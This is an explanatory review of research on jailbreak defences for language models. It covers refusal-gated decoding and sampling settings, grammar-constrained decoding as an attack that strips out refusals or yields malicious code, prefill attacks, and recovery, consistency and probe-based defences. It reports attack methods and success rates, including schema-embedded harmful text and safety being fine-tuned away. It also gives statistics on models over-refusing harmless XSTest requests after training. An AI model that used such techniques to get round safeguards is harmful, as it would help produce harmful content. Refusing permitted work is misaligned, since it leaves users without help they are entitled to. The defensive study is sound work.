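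Some users have good reasons to want a high temperature, such as getting more varied stories. Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which aims to allow this variety without losing refusals. Before sampling, the software checks whether the model's most likely reply begins as a refusal.

The software starts with greedy decoding and, after each token, compares the text so far with a list of refusal openings. A reply that starts with "I" could still become "I cannot", so the software keeps checking. If the next word is "think", no opening on the list fits, so the software discards the text and samples a new reply at the requested temperature. If the greedy reply keeps matching the list, the user receives it. The list combines common phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned for each model.

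Because the discarded text never becomes part of the new reply, the check doesn't change the distribution of replies to requests that pass it.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 requests, about half of which the models ought to refuse. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the check raised this to 98.3%. The improvement is larger when users try repeatedly. For the requests that each model refuses under greedy decoding, the table shows how many got at least one coherent reply other than a refusal in ten draws.

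| Model | Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | Ordinary sampling, temperature 2 | With the check, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |

With the check, most of these requests get the same refusal every time, so repeating a request gains little. The figures aren't rates of harm, because models also refuse some harmless requests.

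The check adds little time because it usually ends within a few tokens. For requests that the model answers, it added between 2.2% and 4.3% to the median response time, whereas writing a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. A second version, which uses a linear probe on the prompt to skip the check in clear cases, added at most 0.5%. For six of the seven models, though, that measurement left out the time to compute the probe's score.

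Most of the remaining failures come from refusals with unusual wording. The software missed 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals and sampled new replies, but most of the new replies were refusals too, so only 4.3% were lost. The tests ran with reasoning switched off and limited replies to 128 tokens, so they don't cover long replies or models that reason before they answer.

More fundamentally, the method preserves the model's greedy decision, whether good or bad. The model still refuses the harmless requests it would have refused anyway, and the method doesn't stop attacks like Chen's, where the most likely reply is already harmful. A prefill would probably defeat it for the same reason. Like other safeguards outside the weights, it protects only hosted models.

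### What a tester should record

Results are hard to compare across studies that use different settings. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) notes that the original tests of three well-known attacks used temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Default settings also vary between models, with Llama 3.1 running at a temperature of 0.6 and Gemma 3 at 1.0 in Lin's tests, so the phrase "default settings" in a report doesn't identify the settings used.

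| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k and any repetition penalty | Together they determine which tokens the software can draw and how often |
| Logit bias and forced formats | They can put a compliant opening first |
| Software version and order of the settings | Applying top-p before or after temperature can keep different tokens |
| Draws per request, and harmful replies for each request | They are needed to estimate the chance of at least one failure |
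| Share of incoherent replies | Nonsense can make a model look safer |

Repeated runs are still necessary at a temperature of zero. Larsen measured how often the labels (refusal, partial answer or compliance) differed among five runs at the same temperature.

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
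| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

The changes at temperature zero come from small numerical differences between runs and from inconsistent judging. Results also depend on which requests are tested. In a closer study of Llama 3.1, 89% of copyright requests got unstable decisions, compared with none of the self-harm requests.

The tester should also state the chance of at least one failure in K draws, which is the formula for repeated attempts averaged over a set R of requests:

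F(K, T) = (1/|R|) Σᵣ [ 1 − (1 − pᵣ(T))ᴷ ]

Here pᵣ(T) is the probability that request r gets a harmful answer in one draw at temperature T. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, uses a more general version that also covers random alterations to the request. In Howard's results, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 2 lost 8.1% of refusals per draw. If every request had that same risk, 57% would have failed at least once in ten draws, but the actual figures were between 14.5% and 38.2%. The gap arises partly because the risk differs between requests, and partly because incoherent text counts as a lost refusal but not as a failure in the ten-draw figures.

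The number of draws a tester needs depends on the purpose. Larsen recommends one for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is enough to identify a model's usual decision on a request, but finding rare failures takes far more draws. In the worked example, a tester would need about 1,210 draws at a temperature of 1 to have a 95% chance of seeing the compliant token once, but only 62 at a temperature of 2. If 50 draws produce no harmful answer, the true rate for that request could still be nearly 6%.

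## Checking structured output

Sampling settings change how often an unlikely opening appears, but an output format can guarantee one. Constrained decoding usually forbids the tokens that open a refusal.

### From a schema to the next token

A developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of value each one takes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the server converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply. After each token, the server uses the grammar to determine which tokens could come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. OpenAI added this step, called constrained decoding, because training alone wasn't reliable enough. In the company's tests, its newest model at the time matched complex schemas 93% of the time without constrained decoding and 100% of the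 time with it.

Suppose a schema for a desk lamp requires one field, "price", containing a number. The grammar forces the model to begin with a curly brace, the field name and a colon. The model determines only the price. It can start with any digit, then add another, write a decimal point or close the record. Once the record is closed, the grammar allows only the end-of-reply token.

If A is the set of tokens allowed at step t, the new probability of a token v in A is

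P_G(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = P(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σᵤ P(u | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens u in A, and every token outside A gets zero. Suppose a model would open its reply to some request with a refusal with probability 0.95, with a brace with probability 0.01 and with something else with probability 0.04. If the grammar permits only the brace, the brace's new probability is

0.01 / 0.01 = 1

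The refusal is gone, although nobody has changed the prompt or the weights. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the denominator the feasible mass. When it is small, as here, the format rules out the tokens to which the model gave most of the probability.

The grammar checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that constrained output can therefore follow a different distribution from the valid replies the model would write unaided. Suppose a grammar allows two openings, which the model picks with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Without the grammar, the model would go on to write a valid reply 10% of the time after the first and 90% of the time after the second. Constrained decoding picks the first opening 60% of the time, but only 14% of the model's own valid replies start that way.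 A grammar can thus push a model into text it would rarely write unaided, where safety training has also had the least effect.

Where a grammar allows only one continuation, it works like a prefill, except that it can apply anywhere in the reply. It can also block the end-of-reply token, so the model can't stop early, and it can block other behaviours in the same way. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a JSON grammar can prevent the model from producing the tags that start a tool call.

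Hosted services can allow refusals that don't match the schema. OpenAI returns them in a separate field. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current guide for Claude, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the server labels the response as a refusal. The worked example therefore fits a plain grammar engine, such as those people use to run open-weight models, better than it fits these two services.

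### Two studies of grammars as an attack surface

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, tested 13 models with schemas that an attacker controls. They took harmful requests from five standard collections and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. Their simpler attack put harmful text in the schema itself. It succeeded 95.8% of the time on average on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the same requests sent as ordinary messages succeeded between about 7% and 39% of the time, depending on the collection. The second attack was designed to get past filters. With no filter in place, it succeeded between 94.3% and 99.5% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

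In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026), Zhang, Lu and Li tested an attack that puts no harmful text in the grammar. They sent 502 requests for malicious programs, drawn from RMCBench and MalwareBench, to five local models and five accessed through an API. They tested each model with no grammar and with an ordinary Python grammar, and averaged the results over three runs. The grammar raised the average success rate from 54.9% to 81.8% on the local models and from 22.0% to 67.4% on the API models.

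The researchers also measured how often the code carried out the malicious request, because a harmful reply may not be a working program. The table gives both measures for some of the models on RMCBench.

| Model | Harmful reply, no grammar | Harmful reply, Python grammar | Code does what was asked, no grammar | Code does what was asked, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32% | 55% | 26% | 44% |
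| gpt-oss-120b | 15% | 66% | 14% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20% | 86% | 17% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 27% | 83% | 23% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 63% | 36% | 39% |

The effect was small for Llama 3, which already answered most of the requests. Another language model scored both measures by reading the code. It agreed with people on 87 of 100 replies for the first measure and 85 for the second. Grammars for C++ and Java had a similar effect on the two models the researchers tried.

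Neither study tested Claude. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who had their first results by early 2025, left it out because its API could not enforce a schema. Anthropic added this feature in November 2025, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*.

### Three possible causes

A model constrained by a schema might give harmful answers because it can no longer refuse, because the schema contains harmful text, or because models tend to fill in whatever form they receive. A defence against one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

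The Python experiment is the best evidence for the first cause, since it used an ordinary grammar and kept the requests the same. Zhang, Lu and Li also gave Qwen2.5-Coder 7B extra training in refusing. The attack's success rate fell from 28% to 5% without a grammar, but only from 83% to 77% with one. The model had learned to refuse in words, which the grammar didn't allow. It could still have written a harmless program, as GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini often did by answering with a Python statement that does nothing.

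Zhang, Li and colleagues tested attacks whose schemas added harmful text and a fixed format together, so the results don't separate the effects of the two. They also measured next-token probabilities in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. The JSON format alone roughly halved the probability of refusing, and adding the harmful text eliminated direct refusals. This suggests that both matter, at least in that model. The loss of a way to refuse can't easily explain the results for GPT-4o, since OpenAI says its models can still refuse when a schema applies. But OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether a model can switch to a refusal after it has begun to fill in the fields.

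In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) studied form-filling without harmful content. Models saw social media posts that listed the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and were asked what people thought, so any specific answer had to be invented. GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 1 of 40 trials when it could respond in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a required field. When the field also accepted "insufficient evidence", it chose that option every time.

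Weaker models, by contrast, rarely used the option to decline, which helps only if a model has learned when to use it. Usman enforced a grammar that included this option on five open-weight models. In about 200 trials, none used it in the three fields that mattered, though two used it 12 times in a fourth. But these models had also invented answers in 82% to 100% of trials in prose, so the format can't explain much of the failure.

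The format can also weaken refusals when no grammar is active. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) compared tool descriptions written as schemas with the same information in plain text. With schemas, the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker at the first generated token, and harmful requests looked more like harmless ones. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful requests as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. The models could still refuse in words, but on the Chinese questions GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 31% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0% to 72%. The questions also supplied the harmful options, so they mix the second and third causes.

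### Screening schemas

A service that checks only the user's message will miss harmful text in a schema. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a prompt filter made no difference to the plainer attack on any of nine models. When they ran the schema through Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful text, that attack's average success rate fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. Treating the schema as user input is therefore worthwhile and requires no change to the model.

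The same classifier flagged only 1.7% of the schemas in the second attack. A stronger screen, which had GPT-4o read the prompt and schema together, flagged 24.2%, and the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. The study reports no false positive rate for any of these screens. A company would need to measure that rate on its customers' ordinary schemas before blocking requests, especially on schemas from customers who moderate content and have legitimate reasons to list harmful categories.

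Screening a schema can't stop the Python attack, because the grammar contains nothing harmful. The harmful request is in the prompt, so an ordinary prompt filter might catch it, but Zhang, Lu and Li didn't test one. They assumed that the developer could change only the model.

### Keeping a refusal available

If a schema leaves the model no way to refuse, the most direct fix is to add one. A company that writes its own schemas can add a value such as "cannot help" to each field with a fixed list of answers, or let the model reply with only a short refusal message. The second option is safer because the model doesn't have to produce the other fields first. On a public service, the provider has to add the refusal option, since an attacker would leave it out.

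Neither grammar study tested an added refusal option on harmful requests, so the evidence is indirect. In the multiple-choice experiment, adding a refusal option or a safety reminder greatly reduced harmful answers in several of the more capable models, often to nearly zero, but the effect varied between models. Usman's results suggest the same difference between models. An instruction in the system prompt is a poor substitute for a refusal option. Usman told six models not to guess people's opinions, but when the output fields were required, the instruction made no difference to four of them.

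Users who can supply their own grammar can also block a refusal that always takes the same form. When Zhang, Lu and Li disallowed the do-nothing statement that GPT-5 had been using, the attack's success rate on RMCBench rose from 55% to 70%. They therefore trained three models to respond harmlessly in many ways. For each of 2,000 malicious requests, the training data ranked a refusal in words above unrelated harmless code, and harmless code above malicious code. The table shows the average attack success rates on the two collections.

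| Model | Grammar | Original | Trained on refusals only | Trained on harmless code too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Python | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Python | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

The researchers then had another model tighten the grammar for up to ten rounds to rule out the harmless replies. The highest success rate for any model and collection was 12.6%, but they counted only the last round's reply, and an attacker could keep the best reply from any round. The training lowered Llama 3's first-attempt score on ordinary programming tasks from 53.7% to 46.9%, while the two Qwen models' scores changed by about two points. When a trained model mistakes a legitimate request for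 a malicious one, the user gets unrelated code and no explanation. A hosted service can avoid this by returning the refusal outside the grammar.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested circuit breakers, a more general training method that disrupts a model's internal state when harmful content starts to form. On 50 requests to Llama 3 8B, it cut the plainer attack's success rate from 84% to 32% and barely affected how often the model produced valid JSON on ordinary tasks. Combining the schema with a prompt-based jailbreak raised the rate back to 78%. The researchers also propose refusal tokens that no grammar can remove, but haven't built them. On open-weight models, such tokens would work only if the person running the model left them in place.

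### Judging the content and limiting fixed text

A service can also check the finished reply before returning it, because a harmful answer has to appear there whatever the schema contains. The check should cover the whole record, including field names and any text the schema supplied. The answer "No", for example, means little without the question "Does the library open on Monday?" Neither grammar study measured how many attacks such a check would catch. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that an attack would be hard to distinguish from a legitimate record of a safety test, because the two can look identical.

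A provider can also limit how much fixed text a schema may contain, which matters most if it has withdrawn prefilling. According to Anthropic's guide, prefilling doesn't work with JSON outputs, but its schemas accept fields with a fixed value, which the model has to write. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) offers a way to measure fixed text by counting the bits of freedom a grammar leaves at each token. The count is zero where the text is fixed and at most log₂ of the vocabulary size (about 17.6 bits for gpt-oss) where anything is allowed. A provider could reject schemas with long runs of zero-bit tokens, since most ordinary schemas need fixed text only for short names and labels.

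Current schema limits are far too loose for this purpose. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, allows 120,000 characters of names and fixed values in a schema, or roughly 20,000 words. Anthropic's published limits, such as a maximum of 24 optional fields, exist to keep grammars quick to compile. Neither grammar study tested a tighter cap, and a tighter cap would do nothing against an ordinary programming-language grammar.

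## Training a model to recover from a harmful opening

Developers train the model to return to refusing when its reply already contains part of a harmful answer, a situation that ordinary safety training hardly covers. This training changes the model itself, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the protection, unlike with schema checks and limits on prefilling.

### Refusals that start partway through an answer

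Qi and colleagues made the missing examples artificially. Each safety recovery example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. If k is 4, the harmful part might be only "Step 1: Take", and the refusal begins mid-sentence.

The training minimises

L(θ) = α · E[ −log Pθ(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log Pθ(y′ | x′) ]

E is the average over examples. The first term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability after the partial answer. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model isn't trained to write them. The second term preserves normal behaviour by training on harmless requests x′ and the original model's own answers y′. The researchers set the weight α to 0.2, with 16 harmful and 64 harmless examples in each training batch.

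For each harmful example, k is 0 half the time and otherwise a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The examples with k = 0 preserve ordinary refusals at the start of a reply. About 30% of all draws are above 40.

Qi and colleagues applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B Chat because Meta's safety training data weren't public. They used 256 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates before and after.

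| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The optimised strings still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. The researchers searched for new strings against the retrained model, so this attack could adapt to it, whereas the prefills stayed the same. Retraining seemed to make the model only slightly less helpful. Llama 2's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

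None of the test requests appeared in training. A jailbroken Llama 2 wrote the harmful answers used for training and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote those used for testing, so the model can't simply have memorised them. But the experiment covered only one model and one type of prefill, the start of a straightforward harmful answer.

### Whether the training must include prefills

Making refusals more robust in general might also protect against prefills. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, developed a method that makes this testable. In many models, refusing depends heavily on one direction in the internal activations, and removing that direction stops most refusals. The researchers find this direction, remove it and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the direction the model now relies on, remove both and train again, for up to ten rounds.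 When they removed all ten directions from a trained Llama 3 8B, it gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests.

After training, the average success rate of six prompt-based jailbreaks across five models fell from 28% to 1.6%. Coalson and Hong also tested the models with prefills, which the training had not included, using the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening. The average success rate of these prefills fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, it was at most 5.5% for two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama 3 8B, depending on the length of the prefill. Llama 3 8B accounts for about 17 points of the 21.7% average, although it resisted prompt-based jailbreaks better than any of the other models, with an average success rate of 0.5%.

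Kwon's experiments suggest that if a prefill works mainly because the model continues the text it finds, extra refusal mechanisms may not be enough to stop the model from continuing. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training on prefills.

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison. Their method mainly protects open-weight models against people who edit out the refusal direction, but its training objective includes a recovery term that rewards refusals after an agreeable opening. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with and without this term and used a classifier to rate the harm in prefilled replies from 0 to 1. The average was 0.101 for the original model, 0.062 after training without the recovery term and 0.022 after training with it, so the term accounted for about half of the improvement.

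A model with stronger refusals can even be more vulnerable to prefills. ReFAT, an earlier defence that also trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed, raised the same model's score under prefills to 0.528. Brugere and colleagues report that adding their recovery term to ReFAT substantially reduced this harm.

### Training outputs or internal activations

Recovery training needs a written refusal for every harmful request. Consistency training instead teaches a model to respond to an altered input as it would to the original. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it to prefills, with the bare request as the original and the request plus a prefill as the altered version. The target is the probability distribution that the untrained model, P₀, gives for the first token of its reply to the bare request. The training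 minimises

L = (1/k) Σⱼ D( P₀(· | x), Pθ(· | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) )

The sum runs over the k positions of the prefill, and D is the KL divergence. Suppose that, before this training, the model would begin its reply with "I", the start of a refusal, 95% of the time. Training then pushes the probability of "I" towards 95% at every position in the prefill. A small additional term trains the model on complete refusals.

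The researchers also tried matching the model's internal activations or attention patterns over the request. This gives almost no useful training signal, because a prefill can't affect what the model computes there. The table shows how many percentage points the prefills added to each model's compliance rate.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| Matching outputs | 0 | 0 |
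| Matching activations | 50 | 80 |
| Matching attention patterns | 46 | 36 |

The measure subtracts the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one. A model that answered 30% of harmful requests in both cases would also score zero, so the result shows that the prefills did not increase compliance, not that the models refused everything. The test used 50 request-prefill pairs, too few to rule out a weakness of a few percent. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%.

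The four methods differ in what they train and in how different the test prefills were from the training data.

| Method | What the model learns to produce | Prefills in training | What was new in the prefill test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | A refusal after part of a harmful answer | Up to 100 tokens of an answer | Requests and the model that wrote the answers |
| Consistency training | The opening it would have chosen without a prefill | 23 types | Requests and the source of the prefills |
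| Fail-closed alignment | A refusal without the directions it used before | None | All prefills |
| INSEP | A refusal after an agreeable opening, and after weight editing | 86 short openings | Requests and openings |

These studies measure success differently, so their results don't show which method works best.

### Training an explicit decision

*ShallowDefend* uses the strong influence of the first tokens instead of trying to reduce it. The model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the conversation's known label (harmful or harmless) and is followed by a reply. This requires no judge model. An optional setting trains only the tokens up to the decision.

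The method targets jailbreaks spread over several messages. Averaged over five sets of these jailbreaks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. The reply depends heavily on the decision, since every reply was safe when the researchers forced a decision to refuse, even before training.

That dependence is a weakness if an attacker can write the start of the reply, including the assessment and the decision. As described earlier, overwriting the decision could make replies less safe even after training. The method therefore suits services that block prefills better than models that anyone can run.

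### How deep the training should go

In Qi's experiment, training examples contained at most 100 tokens of harmful text, and test prefills were at most 40 tokens long. Coalson and Hong tested prefills of up to 25 tokens. Neither test shows whether a model would recover after a full page of a harmful answer. Even within Qi's trained range, the attack success rate rose slightly as the prefill got longer, from 2.8% to 4.5%.

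Protection could weaken beyond the trained range because the model was not trained to refuse there and because a longer harmful passage gives it more text to continue. Qi's training did increase the divergence from the base model at later positions, but Young's analysis, described earlier, implies that this alone doesn't prove the model would recover.

Extending the range of depths leaves fewer training examples at each depth. Qi's 256 requests, each used ten times, give about 13 examples for every depth from 1 to 100. Drawing k evenly from 1 to 1,000 would give about one. A developer could instead draw k on a logarithmic scale, so that depths of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each get a third of the prefilled examples. Either way, the test should go deeper than the training, for example to 2,000 tokens after training to 1,000.

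Recovery examples also place the harmful text at the start of the reply. Lyu and colleagues inserted it after an unfinished refusal, and a model trained only on harmful openings might not recover in that case. Training the model to do so would require examples in which the reply starts to refuse, turns harmful, and then refuses again.

### Varied openings and memorised ones

If the same few openings appear throughout training, the model may learn to refuse only after those phrases. INSEP's training reduces this risk by drawing an opening at random for every harmful request at every step. The pool of openings ranges from formal to terse and includes numbered lists, headings and blocks of code. The test uses openings from outside the pool, including one that turns the request into a title. Across eight models, the average harm score under prefills was 0.036, compared with 0.339 without a defence.

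The test openings were worded differently from the training openings but were similar in type, since most in both sets express agreement or begin a document. In Struppek's study, general agreement was one of the weaker strategies. Gautam and colleagues trained on all 23 of Struppek's types, which gives broader coverage but leaves no unseen type for testing. A stricter test would be to train on 18 types and test on the other five. It should also include openings written for the trained model, because such openings worked best on the models that resisted general ones.

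Reasoning models need training examples with harmful openings in both the reasoning and the answer. Brůna found that injected reasoning can make an answer prefix more effective, so training on prefilled answers alone would leave out the stronger combination. Coalson and Hong excluded reasoning models from their tests and noted that these models may refuse through different internal mechanisms.

### Harmless data and excessive refusal

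Qi measured helpfulness with ordinary instructions, which give a model little reason to refuse. Coalson and Hong also tested recovery training on XSTest, a collection of harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the average success rate of the six prompt-based jailbreaks and the share of 50 XSTest requests that each model answered, before and after recovery training.

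| Model | Jailbreak success | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% |

Three of the five models refused most of these harmless requests after training, although all five still answered about 96% or 97% of ordinary instructions. Llama 3's score on multi-turn conversations also fell, from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Recovery training can therefore degrade a model much more than Qi's result for Llama 2 suggests.

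Gemma 2 9B kept its helpfulness but gained little protection. One jailbreak, which reverses the order of the words in the request, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after training. This jailbreak almost eliminated the activity along the model's refusal direction. When the researchers restored that activity, the success rate fell to 0%, while a random change of the same size left it at 80%. The training apparently left this model dependent on a single internal signal.

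Adding more harmless data doesn't reliably prevent excessive refusal. Harmless examples made up four fifths of Qi's batches and half of ShallowDefend's training conversations. ShallowDefend's training still raised refusals of XSTest requests from 10% to 20% for Llama 3.1 and from 7% to 26% for Qwen3. The harmless examples in both datasets were ordinary requests, so the models had little practice at telling borderline requests from harmful ones.

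Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest requests among the 4,700 harmless examples for their own method. The resulting Llama 3 model answered 92% of a separate sample of XSTest requests. It may have done well partly because it was familiar with XSTest's style, so a developer should also test on borderline requests from another source.

How much training changes the model may also matter. Coalson and Hong's method preserved helpfulness better with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. The share of harmless requests answered rose from 95% to 97% for Llama 3 and from 86% to 94% for Gemma 2 9B. INSEP also uses low-rank adaptation and raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of excessive refusal only from 5.1% to 6.4%, although its harmless data were ordinary instructions. The choice of model could also explain this small increase, since Qwen2.5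 14B had no such problem with recovery training.

Leaving harmless data out of training can lower a model's harm score while making many of its replies incoherent, so measuring harm alone can make a worse model look better. When Brugere and colleagues removed the harmless-data term, Qwen2.5's harm score under prefills fell from 0.022 to 0.010, but only 59% of its replies were coherent.

### Harmless prefills

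A model should still continue the prefills that developers use for formatting or to resume an interrupted answer. The harmless examples in Qi's and INSEP's training help indirectly, because a model learning a complete answer predicts each token from those before it and so practises continuing partial answers. But those partial answers are in the model's own words and follow plainly harmless requests. They don't include a developer's half-finished JSON or an agreeable opening written by someone else.

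Consistency training needs care because, on harmless requests, it would teach the model to restart its answer after the prefill. If a developer supplied "The primary colours are red, blue and", the model might write "The primary colours" a second time. Gautam and colleagues trained on prefills only for harmful requests, so they didn't directly teach this behaviour, but their prefill test contained no harmless requests, so it didn't check whether the model had learned it anyway.

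Developers can add pairs of training examples in which the reply starts with the same opening but one request is harmful and the other is harmless. The target is a refusal for the harmful request and a direct continuation for the harmless one, so the model can't learn which to produce from the opening alone. The test should measure how often the model continues harmless prefills without refusing, restarting or commenting on them. Training a model to report text it didn't write is a separate goal and could make such comments more common.

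### Removal by later training

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can weaken its recovery training, deliberately or by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 2 and the recovery-trained version on the same datasets and measured how often each gave harmful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
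| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training protected well against accidental damage from harmless data, but after deliberate fine-tuning the model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can add Qi's penalty on changes to the first few tokens. With the penalty and a gradual start to the training, the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 5.2% of requests after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples.

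An attacker with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model without the penalty. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with INSEP's protection had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. None of the six other defences did much better.

Qi's figures come from requests without prefills, so they don't show whether a model trained to recover from a harmful opening can still do so after fine-tuning on harmless data. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own data should repeat the prefill test afterward.

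## Intervening while the reply is being written

Ordinary fine-tuning can quickly undo recovery training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B on harmless instructions. Within 50 steps, the share of harmful requests it refused after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. A company that runs the model on its own servers can instead leave the weights alone and intervene as the model writes.

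*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early defence of this kind, acts on only the first two tokens of the reply. It raises the probability of a refusal at those positions, using a copy of the model trained to refuse more readily. This added only 3% to 7% to the generation time, but in 31 of 250 replies the model refused at first and then complied. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prompt-based jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 7B, which gave safe replies 31% of the time without a defence and 33% with SafeDecoding. Newer defences stay active throughout the reply.

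### Opening a new turn partway through

Any-Depth Alignment uses the assistant header, the control tokens with which the chat template opens an assistant turn. They usually include a word for the model's role, such as "assistant". At regular intervals, the server runs a check:

1. It branches the unfinished reply, reusing the stored results so that it doesn't have to process the text again.
2. It adds the assistant header to the branch, as if the model were about to start a new message.
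3. In the "rethinking" version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens on the branch, and the server searches them for a refusal. In the probe version, the model writes nothing, and a linear probe reads its activations at one of the header tokens.
4. If the check finds a refusal or a sign of harm, the server stops the reply. Otherwise it discards the branch, and the original reply continues as if nothing had happened.

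Suppose a model is 100 tokens into a bread recipe. On the branch, it might start the recipe again or ask whether the user needs anything else. Neither is a refusal, so the server discards the branch without showing it to the user.

The probe converts the activations h at the header token into a score between 0 and 1:

harm score = 1 / (1 + exp( −(w · h + b) ))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used 11,000 harmful answers and 22,000 harmless ones, cut each to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens. This gave them about 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation.

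### Why the header carries a safety signal

In ordinary safety training, a refusal nearly always comes right after the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to collect evidence of harm at the header tokens, and does so again wherever they appear.

Their measurements support the claim about location. Probes at an inserted header token classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly in every model family tested, and probes at the last token of the reply did considerably worse. Inserting a line break instead of a header token also gave a weaker signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart at the start of the reply, but they became easier to distinguish at the header as the reply got longer. In Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusing were almost inactive during a harmful passage and became active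 at the inserted header.

These results don't prove that refusal training put the signal there, but probing base models would test that. The rethinking version may also work for a simpler reason. Kwon found that a prefill succeeds mostly because the model continues the text it finds. A header ends the unfinished sentence, so the model can more naturally begin with a refusal.

### Harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens

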